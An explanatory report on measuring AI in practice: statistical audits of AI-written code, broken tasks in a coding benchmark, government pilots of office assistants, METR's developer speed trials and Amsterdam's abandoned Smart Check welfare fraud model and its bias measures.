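In everyday use, developers merge most AI changes. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on 25,264 changes that agents proposed on GitHub in mid-2025. Of those handled by a single person, 81.2% were merged. This does not contradict METR, because in most cases one developer read the agent's work, corrected it and merged it. That developer had often asked for the change and was not a blind or independent reviewer.

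A merged change can also turn out badly. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent changes and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 delivered the gain, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Even a careful reader cannot reliably tell from code how fast it will run, so auditors need to measure speed to check claims like these.

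### Designing an audit of AI output

METR's method also works outside open-source software, for any AI output that people can check one item at a time. For example, a company that merges 10,000 AI-written changes a month could use it to estimate how many contain a serious error.

The company has to define a serious error before anyone sees the sample. It might count changes that lose data, expose private information or fail to do the task, and record poor style separately. FrontierCode similarly distinguishes faults that block a merge from faults that only lower the score. If the output is a decision about a person, the standard also has to cover bias between groups. Tests that the agent writes are a weak substitute for a standard. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained either weak explicit checks of the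 program's behaviour or no explicit checks.

The company then draws a random sample from all the merged changes, because the changes users complain about are not typical. The sample size it needs hardly depends on the total number of changes. Banik read 384 of the 86,156 by hand. A random sample of 384 estimates a share near one half to within 5 percentage points, whether it comes from ten thousand items or ten million.

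Serious errors matter more in some places than in others. Suppose that 1,000 of the company's changes affect payments or logins. A simple random sample of 600 would include only about 60 of these, so the company instead draws 300 from the high-risk changes and 300 from the other 9,000. The reviewers find serious errors in 24 of the high-risk changes (8%) and six of the others (2%). The overall rate is not 30 out of 600, or 5%, because the sample contains far too many high-risk changes. Each group has to count according to its real share:

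overall rate = 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.6%

The 95% interval for the overall rate is about 1.1% to 4.1%, slightly wider than a simple random sample of 600 would give, but the company knows the high-risk rate to within about 3 percentage points instead of 7.

Reviewers should not know whether a person or an AI system wrote a change, or whether the company considers it high-risk. It is also better to hide the results of earlier checks. METR told its maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader. This applied to both human and AI changes, but it may have made the maintainers less alert to functional errors.

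The sample should include some items that the company already knows to be good, as METR's did, and some that it knows to be bad. METR's division by 68% is exact only if reviewers never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, the share of good changes is:

share of good changes = (share accepted − b) / (g − b)

Here g is the share of known-good items that reviewers accept, and b is the share of known-bad items they accept. In METR's example, reviewers accept 34% of all items and g is 68%, so the estimated share of good items is 50% if b is zero. If b is 10%, the estimate falls to 24/58, or 41%.

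At least two people should review part of the sample independently. Simple percentages of agreement are misleading when errors are rare. If two reviewers each flag 5% of changes at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, almost always because neither flagged anything. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

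Two reviewers who agree on 95% of these changes have a kappa of only 0.47, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. METR split the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers and does not report how often they agreed on the same change.

Disagreements between judges can also help choose which cases an expert examines. In *SecProbe* (2026), two judges rate each security repair from 0 to 100, and an expert examines those on which they differ by more than 20 points. The expert examined 41 repairs and judged 29 incomplete. Eight of those 29 were among the 100 repairs that had passed their tests. At least 8% of the test-passing repairs were therefore incomplete, and the true share may be higher, because the expert did not see repairs on which the judges agreed and both judges could have missed the same fault. An audit should also send the expert a random sample of those repairs.

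### When the sample contains no errors

A clean sample still needs an interval. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n randomly chosen changes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean sample would be just 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 1% limit for the clinic's 300 error-free letters.

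| Changes sampled, with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Possible errors among 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A 1% limit is good enough for the company only if it can accept the harm that 100 bad changes a month could do. One error in a sample of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80% of the known-bad items, the 300 reviews count as only about 240, and the limit becomes 1.25%. The rule does not apply to samples picked because they were easy to review.

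### Auditing the benchmark

An automated test is a standard that someone wrote, and it can be wrong. After its February audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from longer tasks in several programming languages. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. By then, the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

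An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%.

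The faults can bias scores in either direction. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed correct solutions. Others covered too little of the task and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A benchmark with 30% broken tasks can therefore overstate one model's ability and understate another's.

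OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the 30% figure excludes any broken tasks the filter missed. If they had also checked a random sample of 100 of the other 445 tasks and found them all sound, the rule of three would have given a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3%, or 13 more broken tasks.

A later repair of the benchmark suggests that such misses are common. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), mostly from Scale AI, used their own AI-assisted audits to flag 200 tasks, and 23 engineers checked every flag. The engineers found nothing to correct in 45 of these tasks. In a final review of the whole set, the team edited the instructions of 116 more tasks, most of which the audits had not flagged. Of these edits, 94 added something that the tests already required. In all, the team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. This total is not comparable with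 OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, such as scripts that ran more tests than necessary.

The team also tested each repair by having a second engineer write a program from the new instructions alone. This engineer had seen neither the original task nor its solution, and the team kept the repair only if the program passed the hidden tests. The team used the original solution as a known-good item for the grader and an empty change as a known-bad one. On every remaining task, the original solution passes and the empty change fails.

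*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026), which covers a different set of tasks, applies a stricter standard and counts a solution as wrong only if someone has run a script that demonstrates the fault. It leaves 172 solutions undetermined for lack of such a script, although AI reviewers from two model families had both labelled them incorrect.

Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain in the repaired SWE-bench Pro (95% interval 98.4% to 99.8%). Dan and colleagues made the tests match the instructions much more closely, but did not ask the projects' maintainers whether they would merge the solutions.

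## Government pilots of AI office assistants

An office assistant is harder to judge than a code change, which an auditor can mark as right or wrong, because it affects many small tasks a day. Governments that have piloted one have therefore mostly asked staff how much time the assistant saves them. Most of the pilots below used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs to draft text, summarise meetings and search a user's files.

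### Who took part and what they reported

The best-known figure, an average of 26 minutes saved a day, comes from the Government Digital Service (GDS) report *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 UK public bodies had licences, with no comparison group. Near the end, 7,115 users estimated their own savings in a survey by choosing a time band, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. GDS averaged the midpoints of the bands, counted the top band as 60 minutes, and projected the result to 13 working days a year. In a written statement to UK Parliament (2025), the government called the methodology robust. Nine of the 12 bodies kept their licences, according to Microsoft's *AI data drop what happens when you give 20000 people Copilot*, and the government has since expanded to 31,000.

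The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), users kept a diary for a week and recorded how long each Copilot task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department received 300 usable diaries but had no comparison group for them. It also interviewed six colleagues without licences and watched 11 people do set tasks. It found small time savings on most tasks and no robust evidence of higher productivity, which it had not set out to measure in depth. Some users described losing their licences when the pilot ended. In *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote that the findings would inform internal recommendations and that work on value for money was continuing.

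Another of the 12, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), ran its trial until March 2025 with 3,549 licences for head-office staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 users with 2,535 staff who had no licence, and estimates that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The department gave all staff a free, more limited version of Copilot in April 2025, nine months before it published this estimate.

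HMRC, the UK tax authority, allocated 3,000 licences at random in the third phase of its trial. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, the time users reported saving was about 60 minutes a week after HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who responded. That is 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. Random allocation and the adjustments may explain the difference, but so may the type of work, since Microsoft reports that tax workers in the cross-government trial saved only 11 minutes a day.

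Two American states tested ChatGPT instead. Pennsylvania gave it to 175 employees in 14 agencies, who reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. The British averages cover all working days, so the figures are not comparable. In North Carolina, the state treasurer's department ran a 12-week pilot with staff who handle unclaimed property and local government finance, and researchers at North Carolina Central University evaluated it. Staff reported saving 30 to 60 minutes a day.

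| Pilot | Comparison group | Time saved, by users' own account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 UK bodies, 20,000 staff | None | 26 minutes a day | Nine bodies kept their licences |
| Business and Trade, 1,000 staff | Only for interviews and 11 observed sessions | 1.3 hours per document drafted, less for other tasks | Internal recommendations, more work on value for money |
| Work and Pensions, 3,549 staff | 2,535 staff without licences | 19 minutes a day | Free version for all staff |
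| HMRC, 3,000 staff | Licences allocated at random | 12 minutes a day | 32,000 licences in 2025, 50,000 planned for 2026 |
| Pennsylvania, 175 staff | None | 95 minutes per day of use | Wider access for state employees |
| North Carolina treasurer | None | 30 to 60 minutes a day | The treasurer argued for wider use |

Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, that the health service was extending Copilot after a 30,000-person trial. This is the largest rollout decision so far, and it followed another self-reported figure, a saving of 43 minutes a day.

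### Volunteers, novelty and missing replies

People who volunteer for a new tool tend to like such tools, and may use them better than their colleagues would. The Department for Business and Trade tried to limit this bias by giving about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff. But fewer than a fifth of those staff returned a diary, compared with more than a third of the volunteers, so they supplied only 18% of the diaries. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, but this is weak evidence that the bias was small, because only about 54 randomly chosen users replied and they may have been the more enthusiastic ones. The department did not report whether the two groups saved different amounts of time.

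The 26-minute figure has the same problem. Only 2% of respondents to the GDS survey said they had not used Copilot at all, whereas Microsoft's usage data showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures differ slightly, but the survey evidently reached mostly active users. If everyone who did not reply saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, and the average that all 20,000 would have reported is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

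A three-month pilot also measures use while the tool is still new to people. At the Department for Business and Trade, half of licence holders used Copilot on 8 October, the busiest day, but the average for working days was 30%. In the cross-government trial, use in Outlook fell 10% from its peak by the end of December, though Christmas may explain part of that. Novelty can also reduce use, because people need time to learn what a tool is good for. According to Microsoft's own research, the habit of using Copilot can take up to 11 weeks to start forming, which would leave a three-month pilot with about two weeks of settled use.

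### Estimating time that nobody spent

Users can time a task they do with the tool, but to report a time saving they also have to estimate how long the task would have taken without it.

They may also forget to subtract wasted effort. If a diary keeper had discarded Copilot's output, or had done a task only because Copilot was there, the Department for Business and Trade counted the time spent as a loss. These corrections turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating an image into a loss of half an hour, and reduced the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Multiplying the published averages by the number of tasks gives a saving of roughly four and a half hours a week per diary before the corrections and about two hours after them. The correction for extra tasks may be too harsh, since a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up can still be useful. But such a summary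 appears in an uncorrected self-report as a large saving, even though it replaced no work.

The department also checked the diaries by having people with and without Copilot do the same tasks. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
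| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average comes from two or three people, so one slow reader could account for most of the gap in summarising. On data analysis, the diaries showed a time saving but the sessions showed a loss. On making slides, the sessions showed a saving but the diaries showed none. These differences do not support the department's conclusion that the sessions and diaries showed similar trends and that bias therefore had little effect on the time savings. Time alone is also a poor measure, because Copilot users finished their slides sooner but their work was much less accurate.

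### What a comparison group of non-users added

In its main analysis, the Department for Work and Pensions compared how long users and non-users said they spent on eight routine tasks, instead of asking for an imagined time. It used regression, a statistical method that adjusts for measured differences between groups. The estimated difference stayed between 10 and 12 minutes when the analysts adjusted for grade, age, job and health, but rose to 19 minutes when they also adjusted for interest in AI.

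The department says the adjustment raised the estimated saving because people who are keen on AI spend longer on such tasks anyway, so a simple comparison hides some of their saving. This is possible, but the survey asked users to recall their initial interest after they had used Copilot for months, and a good experience could have changed what they remembered. Adjusting for something the tool may have changed can create bias instead of removing it, as the department acknowledges. The published 95% interval of 17 to 22 minutes does not account for this possible bias, and it excludes the 11 minutes that the same data gave before the adjustment.

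It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measures. It matches the average of the estimates for eight separate tasks, which range from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for searching. Someone who made all eight savings would gain 155 minutes a day, but when users were asked directly for their total saving, 70% put it at an hour or less. The 19 minutes therefore can't be compared with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial, although both are reported as minutes saved per day.

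### METR's randomised trial

Software developers report similar savings. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) describes a trial in which more than 1,000 technical staff in 50 UK public bodies used AI coding assistants and reported saving an average of 56 minutes a day. METR, which later ran the maintainers' review of AI-written code, tested whether developers judge their own speed accurately.

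In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers logged how long each task took and recorded their screens, which let METR check the logs.

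Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval about 2% to 39%). METR also asked economists and machine learning specialists for predictions, and they expected savings of nearly 40%.

The developers' time logs were also self-reports, but each log covered work that had just happened. The developers went wrong when they compared that work with work they had not done. METR found several likely reasons for the slowdown, including that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest. A tool that makes work less tiring may also make it feel faster.

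The trial shows that capable people who use a tool every day can be wrong about whether it saves them time. A survey average of 26 minutes also relies on people's own estimates, so it could also be wrong, however many people answered. The trial does not show that Copilot slows civil servants down. It included only 16 developers, and the models they used are long out of date. The developers also knew their projects exceptionally well, which left less for an assistant to add, and summarising an unfamiliar report is a very different job.

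### The follow-up and the developers who would not switch AI off

METR began a larger version of its trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The data covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

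METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become less willing to work without AI. Some declined to join because they did not want to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only for the tasks that developers submit. If AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and does nothing for the other 60, the true saving is 20%. But if developers withhold those 40 because they don't want to do them without AI, even a perfectly run trial of the remaining 60 finds no saving. METR therefore thinks the real speed-up is likely to be larger than it measured, but it can't tell from its data how much larger.

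Time measurements had also become less useful, because developers who set several AI agents to work on different tasks at once, as some now did, could not attribute an hour to a single task. METR said it would change the study design, and it considered options including shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning AI use by developer rather than by task.

Office pilots may soon find it harder to form a comparison group, which is easiest to do before people depend on the tool. Some users at the Department for Business and Trade, particularly those with disabilities, found it hard to readjust after losing Copilot.

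### Saved time that never becomes output

Even an accurate measure of time saved would not show whether a department gets more done. GDS could not identify how users spent the time they saved. In DWP's survey, 89% of users who answered the question said they used it for other work. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade mentioned using it for strategic work, but also for training sessions and a lunchtime walk. Their colleagues without licences had not noticed any rise in productivity.

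Staff may benefit from spending the time they save on a walk, but this does not shorten a queue of applications. Faster drafting does not shorten the queue either if every letter then waits a week for the same manager's approval. The time saved also comes in small amounts, and ten minutes between two meetings is rarely enough to start another case.

These problems are easy to miss when officials multiply the minutes saved into an annual total. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports a projection, based on an HMRC pilot, of two million hours saved a year. That would be 40 hours a year for each of the 50,000 licences HMRC plans for 2026, or a little under an hour a week. The total is projected from self-reported time, and HMRC could not cut the equivalent number of staff and expect the same work to get done.

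A pilot meant to measure output should count things such as applications decided, letters sent or days a member of the public waits for an answer. Someone should also check a sample for errors, since the easiest way to close more cases is to work less carefully.

### A worked difference-in-differences

Suppose a benefits office gives an AI assistant to one team of caseworkers, and the team goes from closing 40 cases a week in the two months before to 50 in the two months after. A similar team without the assistant goes from 40 to 47 over the same period, perhaps because the office simplified a form.

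| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot team | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Comparison team | 40 | 47 | +7 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the first change minus the second:

(50 − 40) − (47 − 40) = 3 cases a week

In a report based on the pilot team alone, the assistant's estimated effect would be 10 cases instead of 3. The method can be used even if the teams start at different levels. If the comparison team had gone from 60 to 67, the estimate would still be 3, but it would be less obvious that an easier form would add the same number of cases to both teams.

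The estimate assumes that the pilot team would also have gained 7 without the assistant, an assumption evaluators call parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, but the office can repeat the calculation on two earlier periods, when neither team had the tool. The result should be close to zero. If it is 4 in one pair of months and −5 in another, the gap between the teams changes that much without the assistant, and an estimate of 3 is weak evidence that the assistant had an effect.

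Adding teams to a pilot improves the estimate more than adding cases from the same two teams. If ten teams have the tool and ten don't, a good new manager in one team hardly affects the comparison, and the variation in changes between teams in each group shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### A staggered start

Managers often resist a comparison group because it leaves some staff without a tool that others have. A staggered start addresses this objection by eventually giving everyone the tool, in random order. Trial statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design.

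The benefits office might record cases closed and error rates for 12 teams in January and February, before anyone has the assistant. Four randomly chosen teams start using it in March, four in May and four in July. The comparison group is the eight teams still waiting in March and April, then the last four teams in May and June. From July there is no comparison group, so the office has to learn what it needs before then. The first four teams will have had the tool for four months by July, long enough for some of the novelty to wear off.

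Teams that started using the tool earlier are a poor comparison group for teams that start later. Suppose each team handles 3 more cases a week when it starts using the tool, and another 3 after two months of practice. When the May teams start, they gain 3 cases a week, but the March teams gain another 3 over the same period. Comparing the two gains gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the tool appears to have no effect. The office should therefore compare teams that are just starting only with teams that have not yet started.

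It should also decide in January what result would lead to which decision. For example:

- Extend the licences if the whole 95% interval for the gain is above one case a week and the error rate has risen by no more than one percentage point.
- Stop if the whole interval is below one case, or at once if checkers find that the assistant has disclosed personal data.
- In any other case, continue the comparison for two more months, once, and then buy only if the best estimate is above one case.

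The office would base the threshold of one case on the cost of licences and training. If the estimate were 3 with an interval from 1.4 to 4.6, the office would extend the tool's use, provided errors had not risen too far. If the interval were instead −2 to 8, it would run the pilot for two more months. The last rule matters because unclear results are common, and without a rule the office will usually decide based on enthusiasm for the tool. This rule also lets the office buy licences on weaker evidence than the first rule requires, which is reasonable for a licence it can cancel but would not be for a system that decides claims.

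### When a trial may not be worth it

One sensible objection to all this testing is that a licence is cheap and a manager can cancel it. At hypothetical prices of £20 a month for a licence and £25 for an hour of staff time, the tool pays for itself if it saves 48 minutes a month, or about two and a half minutes per working day. HMRC's users reported saving 12 minutes a day, so the purchase would still make sense if they had exaggerated nearly fivefold. A trial large enough to distinguish a daily saving of two minutes from one of three might cost more than the licences.

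Trial results can also come out too late to be useful. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of another AI assistant, appeared in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. A supplier may have changed the model several times by then.

A short pilot to find security problems and obvious faults is enough for a team of 30 people who want help with drafts and meeting notes, provided they check the output and mistakes do little damage. They don't need to measure the time saved precisely, because they would make the same decision whether the assistant saved 8 minutes or 14.

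This argument is much weaker when the purchase is large. At the same invented price, licences for 505,000 people would cost about £121 million a year, far more than even an expensive trial. The argument also fails if a department plans to cut posts because of the hours it expects to save, since it can't easily rehire people if those savings aren't real. Finally, it assumes that the tool saves at least some time, which METR's developers also believed, wrongly.

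Licences become harder to withdraw over time. After a year, staff have built their routines around the tool, and few will volunteer to give it up for a comparison. However, large rollouts usually happen in stages. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* reports that HMRC bought 32,000 licences first and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. An organisation in that position could run a randomised trial by drawing lots for the first batch of licences and counting the work finished by staff with and without them. The trial would cost little more than the counting.

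## Amsterdam's pilot of a welfare fraud model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications, corrected it for bias, piloted it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Unlike the civil servants in the Copilot pilots, applicants could not ignore the AI, and its mistakes could get them investigated. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city shared several versions of the model and ran the journalists' analyses on its confidential data. The figures below come mainly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and from MIT Technology Review's story, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

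### What Smart Check was meant to replace

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. An investigation can delay payments that people urgently need, and investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of their cases.

Smart Check was supposed to take over from caseworkers the job of choosing which welfare applications to investigate, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of those investigations would find errors. It looked for any incorrect application, including honest mistakes. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

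The city had good reasons to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also used a crude risk calculation called the "fraud scorecard". Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* reports that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used it over two decades.

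The team trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can hint at ethnicity. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic affects the score.

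### Four measures of fairness

Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, because other characteristics may be more common in one group. The team therefore had to compare the model's errors between groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | What it shows | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
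| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of people whose applications did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, but the other three measures were higher for non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency.

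An invented example shows what this choice leaves open:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applications that need investigation | 20 | 60 |
| Correct flags | 12 | 32 |
| Wrong flags | 8 | 8 |
| False positive share | 8/100 = 8% | 8/100 = 8% |
| False positive rate | 8/80 = 10% | 8/40 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | 8/20 = 40% | 8/40 = 20% |

Under this model, innocent applicants in group B are twice as likely to be investigated as innocent applicants in group A, even though the model is perfectly fair by the city's measure, the false positive share. The same happened to a lesser degree in Amsterdam, where the false positive share was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones, but the false positive rate was 1.7 times as high.

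The measures conflict because they are linked. If p is the share of a group's applications that need investigation, t the share of those that the model catches, and d the false discovery rate, then:

false positive rate = (p × t / (1 − p)) × (d / (1 − d))

If p differs between two groups but t and d are the same, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

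### The bias found before launch

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, which made this a form of silent running. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

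The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 Western applicants needed investigation, and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants did. A common version of the method counts each of the 50 Western cases 1.1 times and each of the 60 non-Western cases about 0.92 times, and adjusts the cases that didn't need investigation in the opposite direction. In the reweighted data, 55% of each group needs investigation, so the model is less likely to rely on characteristics that happen to distinguish the groups.

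The gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the gap in the false discovery rate (the share of flags that were wrong) grew, and an existing bias against parents also grew. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

### The live pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. According to the entry, an enforcement officer checked whether each flagged application needed investigation, a second officer investigated it, and an employee in another department made the final decision.

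The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were about as likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups.

The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because accounts of the pilot conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, the city could only compare the pilot with earlier months, and a change in who applied might explain part of the result.

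Chance may also explain some of the new bias. The 22% figure was published without a confidence interval. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the gap between women and men would be 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +5.3. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.5, which just excludes zero.

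In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

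No pilot can prove that a model is completely unbiased, so a city has to decide how large a gap it would accept. By the rule of 16, detecting a gap of two percentage points when the error rate is around 10% takes about 3,600 people per group. The pilot had perhaps 800 women. Another year at the same pace would have added about 3,200 more, so de Koning's request made statistical sense for comparing women and men, but not for much smaller groups.

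### Why a correction can fail on new applicants

The training data came from people the city had already investigated, more than half of whom had applications that needed investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 60% of applications that need investigation and 25% of those that do not. Among 1,000 past cases, half of which needed investigation, it would make 300 correct flags and 125 wrong ones. Among 1,000 new applications, 70 of which need investigation, it would make 42 correct flags and about 230 wrong ones. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model's threshold for flagging applications was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

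Nobody has established why the bias reversed. One possibility is that the mix of applicants changed. For example, a model might wrongly flag 20% of people with several registered addresses and 10% of everyone else. If 40% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants have several addresses, the model wrongly flags 14% of each group and looks fair. If those shares are 60% for Dutch applicants and 30% for non-Dutch applicants the next year, the same model wrongly flags 16% of Dutch applicants and 13% of non-Dutch applicants.

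The gap the team corrected may also have been partly due to chance. If the true gap was two points but the old data happened to show four, a correction that removed all four would make the model look fair on the old data but leave a two-point gap in the opposite direction on new cases.

The past decisions were also unreliable because, as the city admitted, labelling cases as needing investigation involved subjective judgement. A researcher at the Dutch statistics office, CBS, had worked with Amsterdam's executive on a related project. In CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, he concludes that fairness formulas do not always produce the promised results, and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

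### The dispute over testing it on people

De Koning defended the project as a scientific effort to find out whether the model worked, and the result partly supports him. Smart Check had passed its bias test and had the approval of the city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte. Only the live pilot showed that it did not work, and the city stopped before using it on everyone. The estimated cost was about €535,000.

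The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected long before the pilot. The city presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and later reduced the number of variables and dropped age in response to its comments. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's contribution valuable, but the council concluded in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It also considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

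Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to using past data to judge what people will do. He also warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole might still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. A substantial bias could easily go unnoticed in a small subgroup, because a measured error rate of 10% among 100 people is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) argues that Dutch policy on algorithms cannot prevent another benefits scandal, and that people still lack sufficient protection from discriminatory risk profiles.

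Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, replies that stopping it was also a choice, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers whose decisions it knew were biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Berkers's argument is strong against anyone who thinks caseworkers are fair, but weaker against the council, because its member Anke van der Vliet says the council always considered the existing process discriminatory.

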